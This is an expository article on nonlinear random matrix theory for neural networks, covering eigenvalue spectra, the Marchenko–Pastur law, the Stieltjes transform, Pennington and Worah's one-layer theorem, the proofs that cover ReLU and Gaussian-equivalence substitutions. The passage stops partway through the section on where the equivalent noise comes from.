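# Nonlinear random matrix theory for neural networks: what matrix spectra can and cannot say about training

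## What a matrix spectrum is and why training depends on it

Random matrix theory predicts how the eigenvalues of large random matrices are distributed. An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The full set of eigenvalues is the matrix's spectrum. For a rectangular matrix A, the squared singular values (the eigenvalues of AAᵀ) play the same role. Although the individual entries of a random matrix are unpredictable, the histogram of its eigenvalues is almost the same on every draw. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2026) traces the subject back to Wishart and Wigner and describes its long use in physics, statistics, finance and wireless communication.

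Random matrix theory seems like a natural fit for neural networks, since an untrained network consists largely of big matrices of random numbers. But the network also applies a nonlinear function between these matrices, which the classical theorems do not cover. In 2017, Pennington and Worah's *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* showed how to include that function when calculating a spectrum. Later work has tried to use spectra to find out how fast a network trains, how well it does on new data, and what it has learned.

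### Layers, weights and four matrices

A layer of a network takes n₀ numbers, forms n₁ weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed function f, the activation function, to each sum. If a matrix W holds the weights and the columns of a matrix X are m examples, the layer's output is Y = f(WX), where f acts on each entry separately. Each row of Y contains one neuron's outputs for the m examples. A very common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A deep network feeds the output of one layer into the next.

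Training starts from random weights, with each entry of W usually drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/n₀. This variance keeps the weighted sums at a steady size however wide the layers are. Gradient descent then repeatedly moves all the weights θ a short way in the direction that reduces the loss L, which measures the error on the training examples: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − s∇L(θ(t)), where s is the learning rate. Theorists often let s shrink towards zero, so that the weights move smoothly in time. The formulas below use this limit, called gradient flow.

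The spectra of four matrices come up often in this field. The Gram matrix M = (1/m) Y Yᵀ records how the outputs of different neurons correlate across the examples. If its eigenvalues are very unequal, the layer has stretched the data in some directions and flattened it in others. The input-output Jacobian contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and its singular values are the factors by which the network scales small changes in the input. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of weights, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss surface. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the fourth matrix, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a network with a single output, the NTK has one row and one column per training example, and each entry is the inner product of the output's gradients with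 respect to the parameters at two examples. When an entry is large, a training step that changes the output on one example also changes it on the other.

Pennington and Worah chose the Gram matrix as their test case because Y appears in the expressions for the network's output, its Jacobian and its Hessian.

### How an eigenvalue sets a learning speed

Least-squares regression shows the link between spectrum and training with nothing else in the way. The model predicts w·x from an input x, and the loss is half the mean squared error. Suppose some true weight vector w* generated the targets without noise. The gradient of the loss is then M(w − w*), where M = (1/m) X Xᵀ is now the Gram matrix of the inputs themselves, and the remaining error h = w* − w obeys

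dh/dt = −Mh.

Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ this becomes an equation for one number, whose solution is

h_λ(t) = h_λ(0) exp(−λt).

The error in each direction, or mode, shrinks independently of the others at a rate set by its eigenvalue λ, so gradient descent learns the directions with large eigenvalues first. If λ is zero, the error in that direction never changes. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call such directions a frozen subspace.

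Suppose a model has two inputs, and their matrix M has 1.25 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2.25, along the direction (1, 1), and 0.25, along (1, −1). If the true weights are (2, 0) and training starts from (0, 0), the initial error (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), so both modes begin with the same amount of error. At t = 2, the first mode retains exp(−4.5), or about 1%, of its error, and the second retains exp(−0.5), or about 61%. The second mode takes until t ≈ 18.4 to fall to 1%, nine times as long as the first.

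The second weight, whose correct value is zero, rises to a peak of about 0.68 near t = 1.1 and then begins to fall. At t = 2 the weights are roughly (1.38, 0.60). Their sum is already close to the correct value of 2, but gradient descent takes much longer to divide that sum correctly between them.

Noise in the targets changes both the path the weights take during training and where they end up. It adds a term to Advani and Saxe's solution that grows from zero towards a value proportional to 1/√λ, so the slow modes also end up fitting the most noise.

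In this small model, M is both the Gram matrix of the inputs and the Hessian of the loss. The NTK is XᵀX, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as M up to the factor 1/m. In a network with hidden layers these matrices differ, and a statement about the spectrum of one may not hold for another.

The exponential law still holds in very wide networks, with the NTK replacing M. Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest NTK eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using a network of width 10,000, and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At those rates, the error along the first mode, an almost constant function, halves in about 15 units of time, and the error along the second halves in about 640. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial output only along the second mode. The wider the network, the more closely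 its error followed the predicted exponential. The outputs of the narrower networks strayed from the straight path to the target and appeared to converge faster, probably because the kernel grew during training.

### Spectra that come from chance alone

If eigenvalues set learning speeds, we need to know which eigenvalues to expect from data with no structure. Let the n₀ inputs be independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. The true covariance matrix is then the identity, and all its eigenvalues equal 1. But gradient descent uses the sample covariance matrix M = (1/m) X Xᵀ. When n₀ stays fixed and m grows, M approaches the identity and every eigenvalue approaches 1. Liao and Mahoney call this the classical regime, and most statistical intuition comes from it.

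Successful networks tend to have many examples and many parameters, often of roughly the same order of magnitude, as Pennington and Worah point out. For this reason they work in the proportional limit: the input dimension, the width and the number of examples all go to infinity while their ratios stay fixed. There M never settles down to the identity. With c = n₀/m, its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, whose density is

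ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcλ), with edges λ± = (1 ± √c)²,

and zero outside the edges. If there are more inputs than examples (c > 1), a further fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues sits exactly at zero.

With 250 inputs and 1,000 examples, c is 1/4 and the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. Every input has a true variance of 1, and so does every normalised combination of inputs, but in the sample some combinations have variances near 0.25 and others near 2.25. Many small sampling errors produce this spread. Two unrelated inputs typically show a sample correlation of about 0.03, but there are 31,125 pairs, and in certain directions the errors add up. Regression on such data would learn its fastest direction nine times as quickly as its slowest, as in the two-mode example, although the two directions do not differ in the population. With 100,000 examples, the edges would be about 0.90 and 1.10.

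The law does not require Gaussian entries. Liao and Mahoney's version assumes independent entries with mean zero, unit variance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The scaling matters when comparing papers. Advani and Saxe give their inputs variance 1/n₀ and do not divide by m, so the edges for a matrix of the same shape are at 1 and 9.

The bulk is the continuous part of the spectrum that randomness produces, and an outlier is a single eigenvalue outside it. In a large matrix with c = 1/4, independent entries of unit variance would be very unlikely to produce an eigenvalue of 4, so an outlier is evidence of structure. The absence of outliers is less conclusive, because a weak pattern can leave the spectrum looking like pure noise.

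### The Stieltjes transform

Few random matrices have a density that one can write down directly. It is usually easier to find an equation for a related function, the Stieltjes transform,

G(z) = ∫ ρ(t)/(z − t) dt,

where z is a complex number away from the spectrum. For a matrix with n eigenvalues λᵢ, this is just the average of 1/(z − λᵢ). The density comes back out through the inversion formula

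ρ(λ) = −(1/π) lim Im G(λ + iε), as ε falls to zero.

The formula is less mysterious than it looks. At the point λ + iε, the eigenvalue λᵢ contributes an imaginary part of −ε/((λ − λᵢ)² + ε²), which is an upside-down bump centred on λᵢ with width about ε and area π. Adding up the bumps, changing the sign and dividing by π gives a smoothed histogram of the eigenvalues. Letting ε shrink removes the smoothing. (Some authors, Liao and Mahoney among them, write t − z in the denominator, which flips the sign of both formulas.)

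For the Marchenko–Pastur law, G solves a quadratic equation:

czG² + (1 − c − z)G + 1 = 0.

For c = 1/4 and z = 1, the solutions are about 0.5 ± 1.94i, and dividing 1.94 by π gives a density of 0.62 at λ = 1. At z = 3 both solutions are real, so the density there is zero. The solutions change from real to complex exactly at the edges, 0.25 and 2.25. Finding a spectrum therefore means finding the right algebraic equation for G, and for one nonlinear layer Pennington and Worah obtained a quartic.

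If the initial error is equal in all directions, the fraction left at training time t is the average of exp(−λt) over the spectrum. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, show that a Fourier or Laplace transform turns this decay curve into the Stieltjes transform, so each determines the other. For c = 1/4, the late decay rate is set by the spectrum's lower edge, 0.25. With fewer examples than input dimensions, the curve levels off at the fraction of directions that the data do not span.

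G is the normalised trace of the resolvent (zI − M)⁻¹, and taking the trace discards the eigenvectors. In the two-input example, targets along (1, 1) and (1, −1) involve the same spectrum, but one takes nine times as long to learn as the other. Predicting training on a particular task also requires knowing how the target lines up with the eigenvectors.

### Two kinds of linearity

Exact results about training mostly concern models that are linear in one sense or another, and two senses are easy to mix up. A deep linear network has several layers and no activation function: its output is W_L···W₂W₁x. It is linear in the data x. It is not linear in its weights, because they multiply one another, and for certain starting weights and data distributions theorists can nevertheless solve its training equations exactly. A linearized network, on the other hand, keeps its activation functions and is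 linear in its parameters. One gets it by cutting off the Taylor expansion of the network around the initial parameters θ₀ after the first term:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats these as the two main ways in which linearity makes deep learning solvable. Training the linearized network is ordinary linear regression on fixed features, and the NTK at initialization determines the learning speeds.

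Sometimes a real network behaves like its linearized version throughout training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. The network's hidden representations, the outputs of its inner layers, barely change in lazy training but change substantially in feature learning.

The smallest deep linear network, with two weights a and b and output abx, can be lazy or not, depending on its initial weights. For a single example with x = 1 and squared loss, the NTK is the number a² + b², and the output error shrinks at that rate. Suppose the weights start at a = b = 10 and the target output is 101. The output must rise from 100 to 101, so both weights grow only to about 10.05 and the NTK goes from 200 to 202. The network is lazy, and a fixed exponential describes its training very well. Now suppose the weights start at a = b = 0.1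 and the target is 1. The output changes by about as much as before, from 0.01 to 1, but the weights must grow tenfold and the NTK goes from 0.02 to 2. Because the rate rises a hundredfold during training, no single exponential fits the error.

Width plays no part in this example, which agrees with Chizat and colleagues' main point that laziness comes from scale. They show that training is lazy when the initial error times the size of the model's second derivative is small compared with the square of its first derivative. The ratio of these two quantities is 0.005 for the first starting point above and about 50 for the second.

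Width matters because of the scaling that usually comes with it. Simon and colleagues explain that an infinitely wide network becomes lazy if its final-layer weights shrink like one over the square root of the width, whereas its weights must move further and its features must change if the final-layer weights shrink like one over the width. Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK stays constant during training in the first limit. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, though they did not think the assumption essential and used ReLU in their experiments. The proof also keeps the dataset fixed while the widths go to infinity, so it does not cover the proportional limit.

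Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime, and concluded that laziness is unlikely to explain the successes of neural networks. Simon and colleagues add that linearized models often overestimate how many examples a network needs. They also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning of language models happens close to the linearized regime, so the theory may have some direct use there.

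### What the activation function breaks, and what training breaks

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes independent entries. The entries of WX are not independent, because all the entries in a column share the same input, but random matrix theory has tools for products of random matrices that work here. But theorems that compute one spectrum from another cannot handle applying f entry by entry, because the spectrum before the activation function does not determine the spectrum after it. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with every entry equal to 1 and the one with 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it both have eigenvalues 2 and 0. ReLU leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into the identity, whose eigenvalues are both 1.

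Pennington and Worah got around the obstacle by computing averages of powers of the Gram matrix directly. Cranston, Kemp and Wang (2026) explain in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* that much of the later work instead replaces the nonlinear matrix with a simpler, usually linear, one that has nearly the same spectrum, so the classical tools apply again.

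Both approaches rely on randomness. The initial W is random because a random number generator produced it, and the theorist knows its distribution exactly. A Gaussian X is an assumption about the data, which may be a poor one for photographs or text. Trained weights are not random in the same sense, because gradient descent adds to the initial matrix a series of corrections computed from the data. Each correction also depends on the initial matrix, because the signals that produced it passed through that matrix. The standard theory of outliers assumes that the pattern (here, the corrections) is independent of the noise (the initial matrix), so it does not apply without modification.

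Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, developed a theory of this dependent case. In wide image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, they found that the Marchenko–Pastur bulk stayed in place while outliers moved away from it. In networks with very many outputs, such as language models, training reshaped the bulk itself. People still use the Marchenko–Pastur edge on trained weights as a practical cut-off between noise and signal. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) applies it to transformers, the architecture behind language models, but describes the threshold as only approximate, because the weights are no longer random Gaussian matrices and may have heavy-tailed spectra.

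## Computing the spectrum of one nonlinear layer

Pennington and Worah worked with a single layer in which the data are as random as the weights. The n₀ × m data matrix X has independent Gaussian entries with variance σₓ², and the n₁ × n₀ weight matrix W has independent Gaussian entries with variance σ_w²/n₀. They wanted the eigenvalue density of M = (1/m) Y Yᵀ, with Y = f(WX), in the proportional limit. Two ratios fix the shape of the problem:

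φ = n₀/m and ψ = n₀/n₁.

The ratio φ/ψ = n₁/m is the number of neurons per example. The formulas below use σₓ = σ_w = 1, so each entry of WX behaves like a standard Gaussian variable z.

The activation function f must have finite moments and a mean of zero, E[f(z)] = 0. ReLU has a mean of 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so we subtract this constant first. Otherwise, it would add a rank-one matrix to Y, creating one outlier eigenvalue but leaving the bulk of the spectrum undisturbed. In a layer of 1,000 uncentered ReLU neurons, the outlier is near 1,000/(2π), or about 160, while the other eigenvalues average about 0.34.

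Everything else about f enters through two averages:

η = E[f(z)²] and ζ = (E[f′(z)])².

η is the variance of a neuron's output, and ζ is the part of that variance that a linear fit explains, because the average slope E[f′(z)] equals E[z f(z)], the slope of the best linear fit to f. So ζ lies between 0 and η, and it equals η only when f is linear. Shifted ReLU has η ≈ 0.341 and ζ = 0.25. Multiplying f by a constant scales η and ζ by the same factor and only stretches the spectrum, so we can set η = 1 for convenience, which gives shifted ReLU ζ ≈ 0.733. For the absolute value, the slopes −1 and 1 cancel, so ζ = 0.

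### From traces to cycles

The moments method finds a density from the averages of its powers. Write μₖ for the average of λᵏ over the spectrum. For large z, the Stieltjes transform is the series

G(z) = 1/z + μ₁/z² + μ₂/z³ + …

and μₖ is also the expected trace of Mᵏ divided by n₁, which one can work out from the entries of Y without knowing any eigenvalue. The first moment is the average squared entry of Y, so μ₁ = η. The second is

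μ₂ = (1/(n₁m²)) Σ E[Y(i₁,j₁) Y(i₂,j₁) Y(i₂,j₂) Y(i₁,j₂)],

where the sum runs over all neurons i₁, i₂ and all examples j₁, j₂. The four factors trace a closed cycle, from neuron i₁ to example j₁, then to neuron i₂, example j₂ and back.

If i₁ = i₂, the cycle becomes a product of two squares, whose mean tends to η². There are about n₁m² such terms, and together they contribute η². If j₁ = j₂ instead, the mean is the same, but there are about n₁²m terms, which contribute η²n₁/m = η²φ/ψ. Terms where both equalities hold are too few to matter.

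In nearly all the terms, however, the two neurons differ and so do the two examples. Hold the examples fixed for a moment. As the weights vary, the weighted sums that one neuron forms for the two examples are Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, the overlap of the two examples, which is typically about 1/√n₀. When f has mean zero and ρ is small, the average of f(u)f(v) over two such numbers is ζρ plus terms of order ρ². The other neuron has independent weights and contributes the same factor. The expected product is therefore about ζ²ρ², which averages to ζ²/n₀ over the examples. Each of these terms is tiny, but there are about n₁²m² of them, and they add up to ζ²n₁/n₀ = ζ²/ψ. The curvature of f affects only the corrections of higher order in ρ, which vanish in the limit even after the summation. Altogether,

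μ₂ = η²(1 + φ/ψ) + ζ²/ψ.

With φ = ψ = η = 1, the second moment is 3 for a linear layer, about 2.54 for shifted ReLU, and 2 for any function with ζ = 0. The mean eigenvalue is 1 in all three cases, so the spectrum widens as the linear part of f grows.

Higher moments involve longer cycles, and Benigni and Péché (2019), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, describe which ones contribute in the limit. When two labels in a long cycle coincide, the cycle pinches into smaller ones. Each coincidence leaves one fewer label to choose, which multiplies the contribution by a factor of order 1/n₀, and this is offset only if the pinch creates a new cycle. The graphs that remain are trees of cycles, in which two cycles meet in at most one point and never share an edge. A cycle with two edges is a squared entry and contributes η. A cycle with 2q edges, for q ≥ 2, contributes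 ζ^q apart from powers of φ and ψ, by the same argument about overlaps.

For μ₃ there are twelve such graphs. Five consist of three two-edge cycles, six consist of a two-edge cycle and a four-edge cycle, and one is the unpinched six-edge cycle. When φ = ψ = η = 1, μ₃ = 5 + 6ζ² + ζ³, which is 12 for a linear layer, about 8.62 for shifted ReLU, and 5 when ζ = 0.

The same counting works when the activation function is itself random. *Optimal denoising of rotationally invariant rectangular matrices* (2022) shows that the proof still holds if the randomness is independent from entry to entry, and that only the definitions of η and ζ change. Dropout, a training technique that sets each output to zero at random, is an easy example. If each output survives with probability p, η becomes pη, because squaring a survival factor of 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, and ζ becomes p²ζ. Dropout therefore lowers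 the ratio ζ/η, which gives the layer the spectrum of a less linear one.

### The theorem and how to use it

To sum over all the graphs at once, Pennington and Worah used a generating function P(t), a power series whose coefficients count the graphs with their weights. Their theorem states that

G(z) = (ψ/z) P(1/(zψ)) + (1 − ψ)/z,

where P solves

P = 1 + (η − ζ) t PφPψ + tζPφPψ / (1 − tζPφPψ),

with Pφ = 1 + (P − 1)φ and Pψ = 1 + (P − 1)ψ.

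We derive the equation for P by splitting each graph at its first cycle. At each example on that cycle, either nothing else is attached, which contributes 1, or another tree of cycles is attached, which contributes (P − 1)φ. Each example therefore contributes a factor Pφ = 1 + (P − 1)φ, and each neuron similarly contributes Pψ. A first cycle with 2q edges passes through q neurons and q examples, so it contributes (tζPφPψ)^q. Summing over q gives the fraction at the end of the equation. This sum gives the two-edge cycle weight ζ instead of η, which the middle term corrects. Expanding P in t gives a first-order coefficient of η and a second-order coefficient of η²(φ + ψ) + ζ². Dividing the second-order coefficient by ψ gives the μ₂ found above.

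Clearing the fractions gives a quartic equation for G. To plot the density, one solves it numerically just above the real axis and applies the inversion formula. Piccolo and Schröder (2021) point out in *Analysis of one-hidden-layer Neural Networks via the Resolvent Method* that the quartic can have several roots whose imaginary part has the right sign. The correct root connects continuously to G ≈ 1/z at large z.

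The edges of the spectrum are easier to compute. Let v = tPφPψ. The theorem then gives P = 1 + (η − ζ)v + ζv/(1 − ζv), and since t = 1/(zψ), z = PφPψ/(ψv). As v moves away from zero along the real line, z approaches the spectrum from outside and turns back at the edge. For 250 inputs, 250 neurons and 1,000 examples, φ = 1/4 and ψ = 1. With η = 1, the turning points are as follows.

| Activation function | ζ | Lower edge | Upper edge |
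|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted absolute value | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0.733 | 0.11 | 3.99 |
| Linear | 1 | 0 | 4.85 |

The first row is the Marchenko–Pastur law for the 250 inputs. When ζ = 0, only the two-edge cycles remain, and the quartic reduces to the Marchenko–Pastur quadratic with c = φ/ψ = n₁/m. So if the layer has as many neurons as inputs, its output has the same limiting spectrum as its input. In the linear case, the coefficient of the fourth power is zero, and the resulting cubic is the known equation for a product of two Gaussian matrices.

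### Memorizing random labels

Pennington and Worah applied the theorem to a random feature model, a network whose hidden weights W stay at their random initial values while only the last layer is trained. The inputs and labels were independent Gaussian noise, so the network could reach a low training loss only by memorizing the labels. They fitted the last layer by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of γ times the sum of that layer's squared weights.

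Ridge regression leaves a fraction (γ/(λ + γ))² of the squared error along an eigenvector of (1/m) YᵀY with eigenvalue λ. The expected training loss is the average of this fraction over the spectrum, in units where predicting zero gives a loss of 1. YᵀY has the same nonzero eigenvalues as YYᵀ, so the loss can be computed from G and its derivative at z = −γ.

As γ goes to zero, the only error left is along eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. For any nonlinear f, there are min(n₁, m) nonzero eigenvalues, and the loss is max(0, 1 − φ/ψ). A linear layer cannot have more nonzero eigenvalues than inputs, however many neurons it has, so if f is linear and ψ < 1, the loss is max(0, 1 − φ).

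All the simulations used φ = 1/2, with ψ = 1/2 in one set and ψ = 3/4 in the other. The first set has as many neurons as examples, so nonlinear networks can reach zero loss, while a linear one cannot go below 1/2. In the second set, the lowest possible loss is 1/3 for nonlinear networks and 1/2 for a linear one. For each run, Pennington and Worah drew a new random polynomial of degree five with a prescribed ratio η/ζ, and the measured losses matched the theoretical curves. Since the polynomials had little else in common, this is good evidence that no other property of f affects the loss.

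For a fixed positive γ, the loss was lower when ζ was smaller. With ψ = 1/2, η = 1 and γ = 0.1, the theorem gives a loss of about 0.52 for a linear layer, 0.23 for shifted ReLU and 0.16 for ζ = 0. Pennington and Worah describe this as greater memorization capacity, but without regularization every nonlinear function reaches the same loss, even an almost linear one. A small ζ lets the network memorize under stronger regularization. In a nearly linear layer, the eigenvalues beyond the first n₀ are at most of order η − ζ, and a penalty larger than that suppresses the corresponding directions.

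### Keeping the spectrum through many layers

The other experiment concerned depth. A very uneven spectrum in a late layer tends to slow learning or make it fail. Batch normalization, a standard remedy, rescales each neuron's outputs to unit variance, which fixes the average eigenvalue but doesn't otherwise constrain the spectrum. Pennington and Worah conjectured that activation functions with ζ = 0 would preserve the whole spectrum through any number of layers.

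The conjecture does not follow from the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the layer's inputs are independent and the outputs of a first layer are not. To test the conjecture, Pennington and Worah used a family of shifted and rescaled piecewise linear functions, all with η = 1, whose slopes before rescaling are 1 for positive inputs and −α for negative ones. The values α = 1, 1/4, 0, −1/4 and −1 give ζ = 0, 0.498, 0.733, 0.884 and 1. The function is the absolute value at α = 1, ReLU at α = 0 and linear at α = −1, up to the shift and rescaling. With φ = 1 and ψ = 3/2, they measured the area between the eigenvalue histogram and the density that the theorem predicts for the first layer.

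After one layer, this distance shrank towards zero for all five functions as the width grew into the thousands. After ten layers, it kept shrinking with width only for ζ = 0. For the others, it levelled off at a value that was small when ζ was small.

Benigni and Péché then proved the conjecture for a bounded, analytic f with ζ = 0, such as cos(x) − e^(−1/2), and a fixed number of layers L, with a rescaling between layers that keeps the variance constant. The spectrum of the last layer follows the Marchenko–Pastur law with c = n_L/m, where n_L is that layer's width. The proof does not cover networks whose depth grows with their width. It also does not cover the absolute value, the function in Pennington and Worah's test, which is neither bounded nor analytic.

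*A Random Matrix Perspective on Mixtures of Nonlinearities in High Dimensions* (Adlam, Levinson and Pennington, 2021) derives equations for data with any limiting spectrum, provided that different examples are nearly orthogonal. The input spectrum appears in these equations only in terms multiplied by ζ, so when ζ = 0 the output follows the Marchenko–Pastur law whatever the input spectrum was. "Preserve" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because Gaussian data keep their spectrum only in the sense that they already had this one. The calculation of μ₂ shows why the input spectrum drops out. A neuron turns the overlap ρ between two examples into ζρ, so a layer with ζ = 0 erases the overlap to leading order, and the next layer again receives examples that look unrelated.

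Piccolo and Schröder proved that no activation function can preserve the spectrum from layer to layer when each neuron has a random bias that is the same for every example. A bias b replaces f(z) with f(z + b), and only a constant function has zero average slope for every b. This limitation does not apply to a network whose biases all start at zero.

### The conjecture about training speed

Pennington and Worah also conjectured that activation functions with ζ near zero would speed up training, at least in its early stages. They drew an analogy with dynamical isometry, in which the singular values of the input-output Jacobian are all close to one. Earlier work had linked this condition to much faster training. They left testing the conjecture to future work.

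Nobody seems to have published one. Benigni and Péché mention the idea but test only spectra. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, still reports it as a conjecture in a review of the field and cites no experiment.

The theorem gives some reason to expect a speed-up when only the last layer is trained, because the eigenvalues of M are then the learning speeds. In the example with 250 neurons and 1,000 examples, the fastest direction learns 9 times as quickly as the slowest for ζ = 0 and about 36 times as quickly for shifted ReLU. For a linear layer, the ratio is unbounded. These ratios don't account for how the target lines up with the eigenvectors. ReLU's large eigenvalues belong mainly to the linear part of the data, so a ReLU layer would learn a roughly linear target along its fast directions. A fixed random layer with ζ = 0 could not generalize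 on such a target in the proportional limit, because it erases the overlaps between new examples and the training examples. Whether any of this carries over to a network that trains all its layers is an empirical question.

The paper by Adlam, Pennington and colleagues comes closest to a test. They study whether a layer performs better when its neurons have different activation functions, and they report the training and test error of ridge regression after the fit is complete. They don't examine how long gradient descent would take to reach that fit.

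A mixture of activation functions can have a lower test error than the best single function, at least when the penalty is too small. In this example, the labels came from a linear rule with noise of variance 2, the ratios were φ = 1/2 and ψ = 1/8, and the penalty was γ = 0.2, which is too small for such noisy labels. The best single function had ζ ≈ 0.634, far from zero, and a test error of about 0.945. A mixture of two functions lowered the error to about 0.783, and simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed (0.785 ± 0.035). In this mixture, one neuron in a thousand was linear with a slope of about 22, and the rest shared a nonlinear function. Using a linear activation function and raising γ to about 2 gives an error of 0.581, so the mixture only partly makes up for a badly chosen penalty. Adlam and colleagues present the mixture as a proof of principle and do not recommend a particular one.

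### Which proofs cover ReLU

Pennington and Worah require the activation function f to have zero mean and finite moments. Shifted ReLU meets these conditions, and their first-layer experiment supports the formula for it. Several later proofs that rederive the quartic assume a smoother function. Benigni and Péché, for example, compute the moments for polynomials whose degree grows slowly with the width, and then approximate f by its Taylor polynomials. This approximation cannot work for ReLU because ReLU has a kink at zero.

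Their condition is stricter than they suggest. It bounds the nth derivative of f by the nth power of a constant on any fixed interval, which forces the Taylor series to converge everywhere. They list tanh among the functions covered, but it fails the condition because its Taylor series around zero converges only up to |x| = π/2. For one layer, Piccolo and Schröder's proof covers such functions, since it requires only that f be infinitely differentiable. They work directly with the resolvent instead of counting graphs.

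*A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* (Dabo and Male, 2024) relaxes the assumptions about the matrices by letting the variance differ from entry to entry in both W and X, but restricts f to odd polynomials.

Two proofs do include ReLU. In *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017) assume only that f is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded), as ReLU and the absolute value are. Baskerville's review mistakenly describes their result as limited to polynomials. They treat the data as fixed and only the weights as random. The spectrum then depends on the matrix Φ of expected products f(w·xᵢ)f(w·xⱼ) over a random weight vector w, so one must compute Φ for each dataset instead of just two numbers. Φ can also depend on features of the weight distribution other than its variance, whereas in Benigni and Péché's setting only the variance matters.

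The proof by Adlam and colleagues assumes that f is differentiable almost everywhere and has finite moments up to the fourth. For Gaussian data and a single activation function, the result reduces to Pennington and Worah's quartic.

| Proof | Activation function | Data and weights | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington and Worah | Zero mean, finite moments | Both Gaussian | Yes, as stated, after shifting |
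| Benigni and Péché | Analytic, with bounded derivative growth | Both with independent, light-tailed entries | No |
| Piccolo and Schröder | Infinitely differentiable | Both with independent entries, finite moments | No |
| Dabo and Male | Odd polynomials | Both with independent entries of unequal variance | No |
| Louart and colleagues | Lipschitz | Fixed data, random weights | Yes |
| Adlam and colleagues | Differentiable almost everywhere | Nearly orthogonal examples, Gaussian weights | Yes |

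Adlam and colleagues also compared their predictions with ReLU layers applied to real images of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and of the digits 0 and 8 from MNIST, each with the mean image subtracted. The predicted and measured densities agreed closely, although such images are not guaranteed to meet the near-orthogonality condition. The paper's proof avoids assuming a smooth nonlinearity by replacing the nonlinear layer with a Gaussian matrix that has the same correlations. This matrix is a linear map of the data plus independent noise.

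## Replacing the nonlinearity by a linear map plus noise, and checking that this is allowed

One substitution makes a nonlinear layer much easier to analyse:

f(WX) ≈ √ζ WX + √(η − ζ) Z,

where Z is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, unrelated to W and X. The right-hand side is the layer's Gaussian equivalent. Its first term is the best linear fit to f, and its second term has the variance that the linear fit misses. For shifted ReLU, the two coefficients are 0.5 and about 0.30. (If f has a negative average slope, the first term changes sign, which does not affect the spectrum.)

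The equivalent contains only sums and products of independent Gaussian matrices. Dabo and Male point out that free probability, the standard theory of such combinations, therefore gives a systematic way to derive the equations for the Stieltjes transform. The result agrees with Pennington and Worah's quartic, and the derivation requires no counting of graphs. But f is a fixed function that adds no randomness, so we still have to explain where the noise comes from.

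### Where the noise comes from

The Hermite polynomials begin with He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and He₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6. When z is a standard Gaussian variable, each has mean zero and variance 1, and no two of them are correlated. A centered activation function with finite variance has the expansion

f(z) = a₁He₁(z) + a₂He₂(z) + a₃He₃(z) + …, with aₖ = E[f(z)Heₖ(z)].

The squared coefficients sum to η, and a₁² = ζ. For shifted ReLU, a₁² = 0.25, a₂² ≈ 0.080, a₃² = 0 and a₄² ≈ 0.007, so the quadratic term accounts for most of what the linear fit leaves out.

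Now take two neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and overlap ρ. Over random Gaussian inputs, their weighted sums u and v have correlation ρ. Hermite polynomials satisfy E[Heₖ(u)Heₖ(v)] = ρᵏ, and polynomials of different degrees stay uncorrelated. The covariance between the two outputs is therefore ζρ + a₂²ρ² + a₃²ρ³ + … Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, write this for all neurons at once as

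ζWWᵀ + a₂²(WWᵀ)^∘2 + a₃²(WWᵀ)^∘3 + …,

where the exponent ∘k raises each entry of the matrix to the kth power.

Suppose the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons. The off-diagonal entries of WWᵀ are typically about 0.03, and together they spread its eigenvalues between 0 and 4. The squared entries average 0.001 and vary around that average by about 0.0014. This variation moves the eigenvalues of (WWᵀ)^∘2 by at most about 0.09, and by less in larger networks. The average adds one outlier and does not change the bulk. In the proportional limit, the terms of degree two and higher therefore contribute only their diagonal to the bulk. This diagonal is η − ζ times the identity matrix, which is exactly the covariance that noise drawn independently for each neuron would have.

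Matching covariances does not prove that the spectra match, because the remainder depends on WX, while the noise that replaces it does not. Péché (2019), in *A note on the Pennington-Worah distribution*, showed that the limiting spectrum is related to that of an information-plus-noise matrix, which is a signal matrix with independent noise added.

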